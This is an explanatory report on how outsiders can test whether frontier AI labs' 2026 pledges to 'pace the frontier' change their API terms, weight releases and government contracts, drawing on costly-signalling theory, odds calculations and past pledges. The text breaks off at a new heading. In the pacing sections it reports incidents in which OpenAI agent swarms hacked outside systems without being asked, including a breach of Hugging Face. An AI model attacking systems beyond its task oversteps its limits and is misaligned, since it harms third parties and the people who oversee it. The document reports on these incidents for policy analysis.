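# How to tell whether AI laboratories' statements about slowing down change their API terms, weight releases and government contracts

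## What the laboratories have said about slowing down

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models said publicly that work on such models should slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI all took that position within one day in September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. To see whether such statements change what the companies do, outsiders can look at the terms on which they sell access to their models, their decisions to publish models for anyone to download, and their contracts with governments.

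A company that intends to slow down can publish the same statement as one that only wants the credit, and in September 2026 companies had good reason to want it. Members of Congress were pressing for action, and Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to bend the rules in their own favour. Sacks's suspicion doesn't prove anything about the companies' motives, but whether they slow down without being forced to is a fair test of their statements.

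### Laboratories, models and access

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models among the most capable yet built. Five American ones matter here: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models behind ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse), and xAI (Grok), which Musk now runs under the name SpaceXAI.

Training a model begins with pretraining, usually the largest stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. Later stages shape its behaviour and improve particular skills. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and may be able to remove its safeguards. A laboratory that publishes weights for download (an open-weight release) cannot recall the copies.

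A laboratory can instead keep the weights and sell the use of the model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the laboratory's or a cloud provider's servers. The API terms are the contract, usage policy and access rules that bind those customers. Unlike with an open-weight release, the laboratory can later tighten a rule or cut off a customer.

A pause and pacing are different, though newspapers often use the words interchangeably. A pause is a temporary halt to a stated activity, such as training or release. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A pause is easier to check because the activity either stopped or it didn't, while checking a claim of pacing requires an estimate of how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

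### From June to the essay of 12 September

Anthropic gave early, conditional support to a coordinated slowdown in June 2026. That same month, it published *When AI builds itself*, which describes the growing part its models play in building their successors. Because a coordinated slowdown requires several companies to act together, Anthropic's support obliges it to do very little until the others agree.

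In July employees of the laboratories published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatures. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Google's vice-president for AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", and that competition presses every company and every country not to slow down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and nobody took on an obligation by signing.

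On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. Since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had advanced drastically faster because models had begun to help build the next generation of models, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's software agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. (Anthropic and OpenAI had by then each paused some training after incidents of this kind, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported.)

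Amodei also responded to the objection that nobody knew what to do with the extra time, which he thinks is why the calls for a pause in 2023 failed. The models of 2023 were too weak to show the faults that worry him, so there was little to learn from studying them, but current models do show those faults. He believes that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

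In the same essay, he wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He also wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so Anthropic would not contradict his statement by training a model later.

The plan has three steps, and they differ a good deal in whom they bind:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier laboratory gives a team of outside assessors continuing access close to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and alone, and called on governments to require it of the others.
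- Democratic coordination: laboratories in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify them.

On 12 September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators see its pace, but it did not promise any particular pace. The promise about evaluators is the only commitment that binds it now. Amodei rightly called evaluators the key step for verifying a pacing commitment, but a laboratory could give them desks and laptops and go on training as fast as before.

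Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. By November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A slowdown by American companies alone would therefore be unlikely to yield the year or two he hopes for, unless export controls on chips widened the gap. The rest of that time would have to come from an agreement with China, though Berkowitz remarked that nobody there was having a similar moment.

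According to Berkowitz, Amodei's essay appeared at ten in the morning, Eastern time. An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman posted at half past twelve that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and at seven in the evening Hassabis called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. Berkowitz counted this as the four biggest laboratories endorsing a slower pace, which accurately describes what they said. Musk and Hassabis made no commitments in their replies, but Altman included a promise about evaluators. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from the antitrust law that restricts agreements between competitors,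 before addressing safety.

### Dissent, and the White House Accord

On 15 September, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model for safety and security reasons, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He was the one head of a laboratory who declined to endorse a slowdown, yet by his own account he had just held a product back, which makes it harder to sort companies by their declarations.

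President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, September 2026). On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, September 2026). He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

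The text of the accord, which bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", explains how Trump and Zuckerberg could put their names to it. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes it at length. Each company undertakes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
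2. An internal team with the power to make sure that those controls work and that somebody fixes what they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train or release a model. The accord commits its signatories to supervision, and they wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. On legislation, they said only that it may make sense to codify the steps over time.

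The accord has few means of enforcement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, noted that it created no new regulatory requirements, and Trump himself called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, so each company picks its own examiner. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, suggests, though, that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to act against a company that breaks a public pledge.

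### The two statements of 30 November

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. A Japanese news report, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), describes them. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start to train it, when they start to use it internally and when they release it generally. Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and the authorities could block those that pose an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. After a large gain in capability, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend, before using the new model to make the next one more capable.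 The authorities could also halt the training or deployment of a model that had reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety standard for that level.

This is a request for a law. Amodei wrote that he wants one because no one should trust "self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) highlights in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

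The essay also describes steps that Anthropic has taken on its own, including a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of its next model and a trial waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei wants the law to impose. It is the first of these statements in which a laboratory specified the length of its own slowdown. Amodei described the measures as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time", and until Anthropic does so, it can drop them at will. The announcement does not seem to have hurt the company with investors. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits'* cites CNBC figures showing that Anthropic's recently listed shares rose about 9% that day, though a single day's trading can have many causes.

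Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the proposal. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to outlaw superintelligent AI, replied that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei was also asking for a law, so the two disagree about which law to pass. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, feared overregulation, with rules that only companies with large legal teams can follow and unsupervised officials who can shut AI down. Mowshowitz asked what is probably the most useful question, which is whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Calling a pause infeasible is different from calling it undesirable, and the worry about authoritarian states no longer applies if those states stop too. Mowshowitz presumes Amodei would not want such a pause, and would like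 him to say so.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, argued for a ceiling on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may outstrip people, whereas Amodei's waiting period restricts speed. The ceiling would rise as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. At the first threshold, they would have to show that they can still reliably monitor what a model does.

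OpenAI favours using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), and has decided to publish its own progress on the measure. That decision is the easiest part of the post to check. The thresholds are still a proposal, and Altman called the whole scheme "a high-level idea".

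OpenAI's central pledge is that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and it called on other leading developers to make the same commitment, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The post commits OpenAI to a condition that the company would itself judge. It doesn't request a law or name an enforcer. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI had already floated an agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, which is closer to pacing than anything in the 2026 post. Three years later, OpenAI's chief scientist signed the employees' letter, whose signatories wrote that the world still lacked the tools to do this.

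### API terms, weights and government contracts in the statements

The employees' letter, OpenAI's post and the four layers of the accord contain nothing about API terms, open-weight releases or government contracts. Amodei's three steps and five principles include no change to Anthropic's terms for selling access, no position on publishing weights, and no condition on selling to governments, which they mention only as regulators and treaty partners.

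Two passages in the accounts of Part 2 touch on weights and API access. Mynavi News reports that pretraining was delayed partly to protect weights better. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. That hold affects what API customers can buy, but its stated purpose is to stop people doing harm with a model, not to slow development.

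A laboratory could leave its API terms, weight releases and government contracts unchanged without breaking Amodei's three-step plan, the accord or OpenAI's pledge, since none of the three mentions them. This omission is not in itself a sign of bad faith, because pacing is mainly about training, and a laboratory could train more slowly while selling its existing models on the same terms.

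## How to turn a statement into claims that can be checked

Because there are no promises about API terms, weight releases or government contracts to look up, an outsider has to establish what a laboratory did promise, and then what it would probably do differently in those three areas if it meant it. It is best to do this before looking at any changes, because someone who already knows what a company changed can nearly always find a sentence in its statement that seems to have announced it.

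### Split the statement into its parts

A promise that outsiders can check has up to seven parts: an actor, an act, a trigger, a date, an exit clause (wording that lets the company end or change the promise on its own judgement), a verifier who confirms that the act took place, and a penalty if it did not. Amodei's September essay has a firm sentence about embedded evaluators ("Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now") and a vague one that begins "We must slow the pace".

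| Part | The evaluator pledge | The call to slow the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Anthropic | "We": Anthropic, the industry or everyone |
| Act | Give outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's | Improve capabilities more slowly, by an unstated amount |
| Trigger | None needed; it applies whatever rivals do | None |
| Date | "Now", but no date for the evaluators' arrival | None |
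| Exit clause | None stated, and nothing that prevents withdrawal | None stated, though Amodei would slow only as far as the lead over China allows |
| Verifier | The evaluators, who know whether they have access | None for the pace itself |
| Penalty | None beyond embarrassment | None |

The evaluator pledge can be restated as a checkable claim that, by a given month, outside evaluators will be working inside Anthropic with the access Amodei described. According to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Anthropic has begun to act on its promise, although a fee that large gives Accenture a reason to keep its client happy.

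Amodei's call to slow the pace contains no checkable claim, because he added that progress "will still seem fast". It would be a mistake to add a number he didn't give and then hold him to it.

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is much more specific. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. That gives an actor, an act and a date, but no verifier. A verifier matters a great deal here because, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out, a data centre training a new model looks from outside just like one answering questions about recipes. The same article recalls the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, where they could not. Like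 atmospheric tests, API terms can be checked from outside, since any customer can read them.

### Fix a baseline and choose comparisons

The baseline is the set of terms, releases and contracts in force just before the statement. Companies often overwrite old policy pages, so the checker needs dated copies of each laboratory's usage policy, service terms, access rules and list of downloadable models, along with government contract notices. These copies can be the checker's own or come from a public web archive. If no copy from before the statement survives, nobody can show that a clause is new.

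The choice of baseline date can decide the result. Anthropic and OpenAI announced pauses in some of their training in August and early September 2026, after the employees' letter of July and before Amodei's essay. The pauses could count as a response to the letter if the baseline is in June, but they came before the statement if the baseline is 11 September. Nolan reports that some people in the industry read them as a response to the letter. Either date is defensible if the checker chooses it before looking at the evidence.

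A comparison laboratory is one that made no statement about slowing down. If it changes its terms in the same month and in the same way as a laboratory that did, the cause is more likely to be something that affects the industry. In an invented example, Anthropic makes a statement and adds 30 days to the time between finishing and releasing a model, while Meta, the comparison laboratory, adds 25. Only the five-day difference needs an explanation specific to Anthropic, and it may be noise.

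Meta is the obvious comparison because Zuckerberg declined to endorse a slowdown, but it is imperfect because Meta also held back a model and signed the White House Accord. Narrower promises allow more comparisons. For example, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay without committing xAI or Google to anything, so both companies can serve as comparisons for Anthropic's January delay.

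### Write down what would count as a change

Before searching, the checker should write down what change would count, how large it would have to be, and by what date it would have to happen. An entry might read, "By 31 March 2027, the laboratory's API terms bar customers from using its newest model to build more capable models for a fixed period." That would count as a pacing measure, but a new ban on questions about weapons would not, because it is a misuse safeguard that a laboratory can adopt without slowing its training. The checker should also list changes in the opposite direction, such as looser access, and record even the searches that find nothing.

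*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists considerations that help in writing such entries. One is how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it signals. A company can quickly reword a usage policy, but it can't turn away a paying customer without losing revenue. Another is context, such as whether a laboratory has published its weights before. A laboratory that never has gives up nothing by withholding the next set, while withholding them is a notable change for one that usually publishes.

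The paper also raises the problem that perverse incentives change what a signal means. Once companies know that outsiders count policy updates, they have a reason to publish more of them.

### Test the rival causes

A change that passes all these tests may still be unrelated to the statement. At least five other causes could explain it, and they tend to leave different evidence.

Security incidents are the best documented of the rival causes. Nolan connects OpenAI's two-week pause with a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by several OpenAI models, and Anthropic's pause with two incidents reported in late July. If an incident explains a pause, the pause should end when the repairs are finished, and laboratories without incidents should carry on. Stopping after an incident is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the company would stop without one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee,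 made this complaint to Nolan when he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the January delay. That would rule out this cause for that delay, but the only evidence so far is Amodei's word.

A government order is easier to rule in or out as a cause, because there is usually a dated document that lists who it covers. A company has not shown restraint if it stops supplying an agency because that agency banned it.

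A laboratory that delays a model because it lacks computing power can look cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* summarises an interview in which Amodei explained that pretraining can take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. A laboratory short of chips would probably delay its next model and also ration its existing ones through lower usage limits or higher prices, both of which are public.

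The same article shows why the checker should look for plans made before the statement. In November 2024, Amodei said that Claude Opus 3.5, which Anthropic had intended to release that year, would come "at some point". A pledge to slow down did not cause that delay. AI companies miss release dates for ordinary reasons, so a late model is weak evidence that a company has deliberately slowed down.

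Commercial motives are the hardest to exclude. In a post of 13 September, quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably, so trading some raw power for reliability was "simply good business". Others have argued that Anthropic's delay served its share listing. A sincere company can also profit from caution, so a commercial motive doesn't show that the company is insincere. Whether the company keeps to the change after it stops being profitable is better evidence.

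### Ask what the promise costs

A company that doesn't mean a promise can copy the words of one that does, but it may be unwilling to copy an expensive act, which is called a costly signal. Michael Spence developed the idea in economics in the 1970s, and the political scientist James Fearon brought it into the study of war in 1997, with two kinds of cost. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, showed that there are four, because a cost can come now or later, and it may or may not depend on whether the sender keeps its word.

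Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied Quek's four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions that bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. Strictly, this definition covers only some of Quek's kinds, because a company bears sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its promise. Their examples include public commitments to test models, which tie the sender's hands; large investments in testing facilities, which are sunk costs; continuing verification, which is an installment cost; and research into models whose workings people can follow, which is a reducible cost because the company may recover the money in other ways.

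The invented cases below apply each kind to a contract clause, a weight release and a cancelled government contract.

| Kind of cost | Contract clause | Weight release | Cancelled contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands: paid later, only if the company breaks its word | Refunds to customers if it launches a model before the agreed tests | Loss of reputation if it publishes weights it promised to withhold | Public embarrassment if it signs the same work again |
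| Sunk: paid now, whatever it does later | Legal fees for rewriting every customer's contract | Fees for outside tests before it publishes | A termination fee |
| Installment: paid later, whatever it does | Yearly audit fees that it cannot cancel | Upkeep, already under contract, of a secure site where researchers study withheld weights | Income lost over the rest of the contract's term |
| Reducible: paid now, recovered if it keeps its word | A deposit that it gets back if it follows the agreed schedule | Tools that let researchers study the model without the weights, useful only while it withholds them | Retraining staff for other work, which pays off if it stays out |

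A laboratory that withholds its weights today can still publish them next month, so a short record of withholding them is weak evidence that it will keep doing so.

Of the four kinds, tied hands and reducible costs can be better evidence than sunk and installment costs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They argue that an aggressive state gains at least as much as a peaceful one from being believed, so it will willingly incur sunk and installment costs and wait to act. These costs do not change what it will prefer to do later. Tied hands and reducible costs can, provided the state would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise.

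Much of this applies to companies too. A laboratory that hoped to head off a strict law might pay a termination fee as readily as a sincere one, but it would hesitate to put down a deposit it expected to forfeit. Patell and Guest add that intentions can change after the signal when new people take over, which at a company could mean a new chief executive or new shareholders. The comparison is inexact because they worry about a state so powerful that nobody could punish it, whereas an AI company still has to deal with courts, regulators and customers.

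Quek also tested how people react to the four kinds of cost. In 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a story in which one country threatens another with war over a piece of territory, and set the cost of the threat at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. High sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than no cost did, but low ones did not. Reducible costs made it more believable even when they were low. The experiments measured what people believe, not who is sincere, and the story was about countries rather than companies. Still, it seems sound for readers of corporate announcements to ignore small sunk costs, as the respondents did.

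Anthropic held back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a similarly capable product, and Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. They also warned that companies may see such costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional. A cancelled contract, for example, may be expensive simply because the negotiations went badly.

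### Weigh the evidence

Suppose that 100 laboratories have promised to slow down and that 20 of them mean it. Suppose too that 60% of the laboratories that mean it tighten their API terms within six months, and that 20% of the others do so for unrelated reasons. Then 12 sincere laboratories and 16 insincere ones tighten their terms, so about 43% of those 28 mean it. Of the 72 that changed nothing, 8 mean it, or about 11%. In a real case, the starting estimate, here 20%, should come from how laboratories kept their earlier pledges.

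The same calculation works for a single company if one uses odds:

new odds = starting odds × (chance of the evidence if the commitment is real ÷ chance of it if not)

A 20% estimate is odds of 1 to 4. If a change is three times as likely under a real commitment as without one, seeing it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. Seeing no change is half as likely under a real commitment (40% against 80%), so it lowers the odds to 1 to 8, or 11%. A change that is equally likely either way leaves the estimate at 20%, however dramatic it looks. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so someone who began at 50% would end at 75% after the same threefold evidence.

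Other possible causes of a change increase the denominator of that fraction. If a security incident would have led 55% of insincere companies to tighten their terms anyway, a sincere company is hardly more likely to do so, and the estimated probability that the commitment is real rises only from 20% to about 21%.

Two changes with the same cause should count as one piece of evidence. Suppose a company tightens its API terms and shelves a weight release, and each change by itself is three times as likely if the company's commitment is real as if it isn't. If the odds that the commitment is real start at 1 to 4, the first change raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. Multiplying by three again for the second change gives 9 to 4, or 69%, but that is correct only if the two decisions were separate. If both followed automatically from one security review, the second was predictable from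 the first, and the estimate should stay at 43%.

Mathur reports that, besides delaying pretraining, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has set up highly restricted computing clusters. Amodei announced these measures in one essay as parts of one programme. They show how large the programme is, but they are not three independent signs that Anthropic means to slow down.

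### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks sees the calls for rules as a commercial strategy. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Albergotti (2025) in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. The New Indian Express traces the theory of regulatory capture to the economist George Stigler, who held that industries generally acquire their regulation. By August 2026 Sacks was calling the idea of federal tests before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

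The argument is that a rich company can wait in the queue and pay the lawyers but a start-up cannot, so the rule protects the companies that asked for it. The American Conservative extends the charge to the evaluators. METR, the testing group that Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. But part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela.

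Amodei replies that Anthropic argued for regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture, and that the rules should cover every American frontier company, including his own. In his second essay he added that Anthropic had repeatedly "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, partly agrees, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. Albergotti concluded from long experience of corporate talk that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

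He may well be right, but the capture argument does not require them to be faking. People can believe a warning and still end up with a rule that shields their company. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so laboratories that support it give up little, and their support is weak evidence of their motives. Their actions before any law exists are better evidence. A company that only wanted protection from rivals would have no reason to delay its own model first, so Anthropic's January delay counts somewhat against Sacks's reading. How much depends on whether Anthropic lost anything by delaying.

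### What antitrust law forbids

Amodei has a point about the legal difficulty of coordination between laboratories, and his plan includes an antitrust waiver, according to The New Indian Express. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among competitors to release better products more slowly would be an obvious target. Good intentions are a poor defence, as a society of engineers found in 1978 when the Supreme Court ruled against its ban on competitive bidding among members. The society had argued that low bids led to unsafe work, but the Court held that anyone who thinks competition is bad for safety should take that argument to Congress. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has recommended that policymakers issue antitrust guidance for the AI market.

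The ban on agreements requires at least two parties, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory that decides by itself to delay training its next model, tighten its API terms, withhold its weights or turn down a government contract. Laboratories may also lobby together for a law, since the courts generally protect joint appeals to the government. A promise to slow down if competitors do the same is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that invited rivals to collude, even when no rival accepted. An unconditional promise is legally safer and easier to check.

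The main obstacle to slowing down alone is commercial. Nolan describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as worried that if they slow too much, customers will leave for a more capable model. Sacks answered that the two companies "are the frontier" and so are able to slow down. But each could still lose customers to the other, and antitrust law makes it difficult for the two to agree to slow down together. Each can still take steps alone that would not lose it too many customers, and Altman accepted this when he said that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. Antitrust law therefore does not excuse a laboratory for changing nothing in its own terms, releases or contracts.

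## How earlier safety pledges held up

Laboratories have made enough safety pledges since 2018 to provide a rough starting estimate for the odds calculation. Most concern testing, disclosure or security. Only a handful would have slowed anyone down, and their record is worse, so treating all the pledges as one group would be misleading.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, the Biden administration secured eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. xAI was not among the sixteen. The signatories promised, among other things, to have their models attacked to find flaws, protect unreleased model weights, label AI-generated images and audio, and report what their models can and cannot do, but none of the eight commitments limited how fast they could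 develop AI.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded all sixteen companies. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators in the original wording, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had done what it promised. Two graders separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording.

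On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Meta scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it also had the least time.

Companies scored lowest on weight security, where eleven of the sixteen, including Meta, scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, but only the lower figure fits their other numbers. With three indicators and sixteen companies, the maximum total was 48 points. No company earned all three points, so the five that scored above zero earned at most two each, for a total of no more than 10 points, or 20.8%.

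The graders counted only what companies chose to publish, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about their defences, so a company that scored zero may still guard its weights well. Scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made media, many of them because they didn't produce any images or audio that needed labels.

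The grades also can't show whether the commitments changed any company's behaviour. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but they had strong commercial reasons to do that anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report what they did for each commitment after a period such as six months, so that outsiders can tell what a company would have done without it. Until companies do so, the 53% is the share of promised practices for which there is some public evidence, not the probability that a laboratory will keep its word, let alone slow down.

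### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next set of pledges did include one about speed. In May 2024, companies signed the commitments that the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and later additions brought the number of signatories to twenty. Each company promised to publish a safety framework naming the levels of risk it would find intolerable and explaining what it would do if it reached them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below those levels.

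The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A month later, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies that had published one, with xAI's still marked as a draft. By November, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories had still published nothing, including all three Chinese ones, which leaves twelve (60%) that had. The number seems not to have risen since, because *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also counts twelve. These include all five laboratories followed here.

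*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have reached 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Stelling and colleagues complain that much of the wording is too vague to determine whether a company has kept its commitments.

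The promise not to develop or deploy certain models is especially hard to check, because each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether it has met them. No signatory is known to have abandoned a model because of the promise, and outsiders can't tell whether that is because no model came close to a threshold.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's charter of April 2018, published when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, contains the most radical promise about speed. OpenAI worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in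 the next two years".

OpenAI does not appear to have ever invoked this clause of its charter. It has never had to explain why, because it decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close that rival has come. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and whose call for pacing Altman endorsed within hours. Someone who takes the charter seriously would want OpenAI to explain why Anthropic does not qualify.

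The superalignment pledge of July 2023 was more concrete. OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips. Chips used for safety research are not available for building stronger models, so the pledge had some bearing on the pace of development. But the words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, which would be a shrinking share of its total as it bought more.

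In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received the promised 20% of computing resources and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it dissolved the team to spread the work across its research groups. That August, Altman described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This is a different promise, because "safety efforts" can include routine work on products about to ship. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to check either version.

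In its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world, so OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. This exit clause is fairly careful, because OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that adjusting its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any such adjustment. The duty to announce makes this exit easier to monitor than the one in the charter, which OpenAI can use without an announcement.

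### Anthropic's pledge to pause

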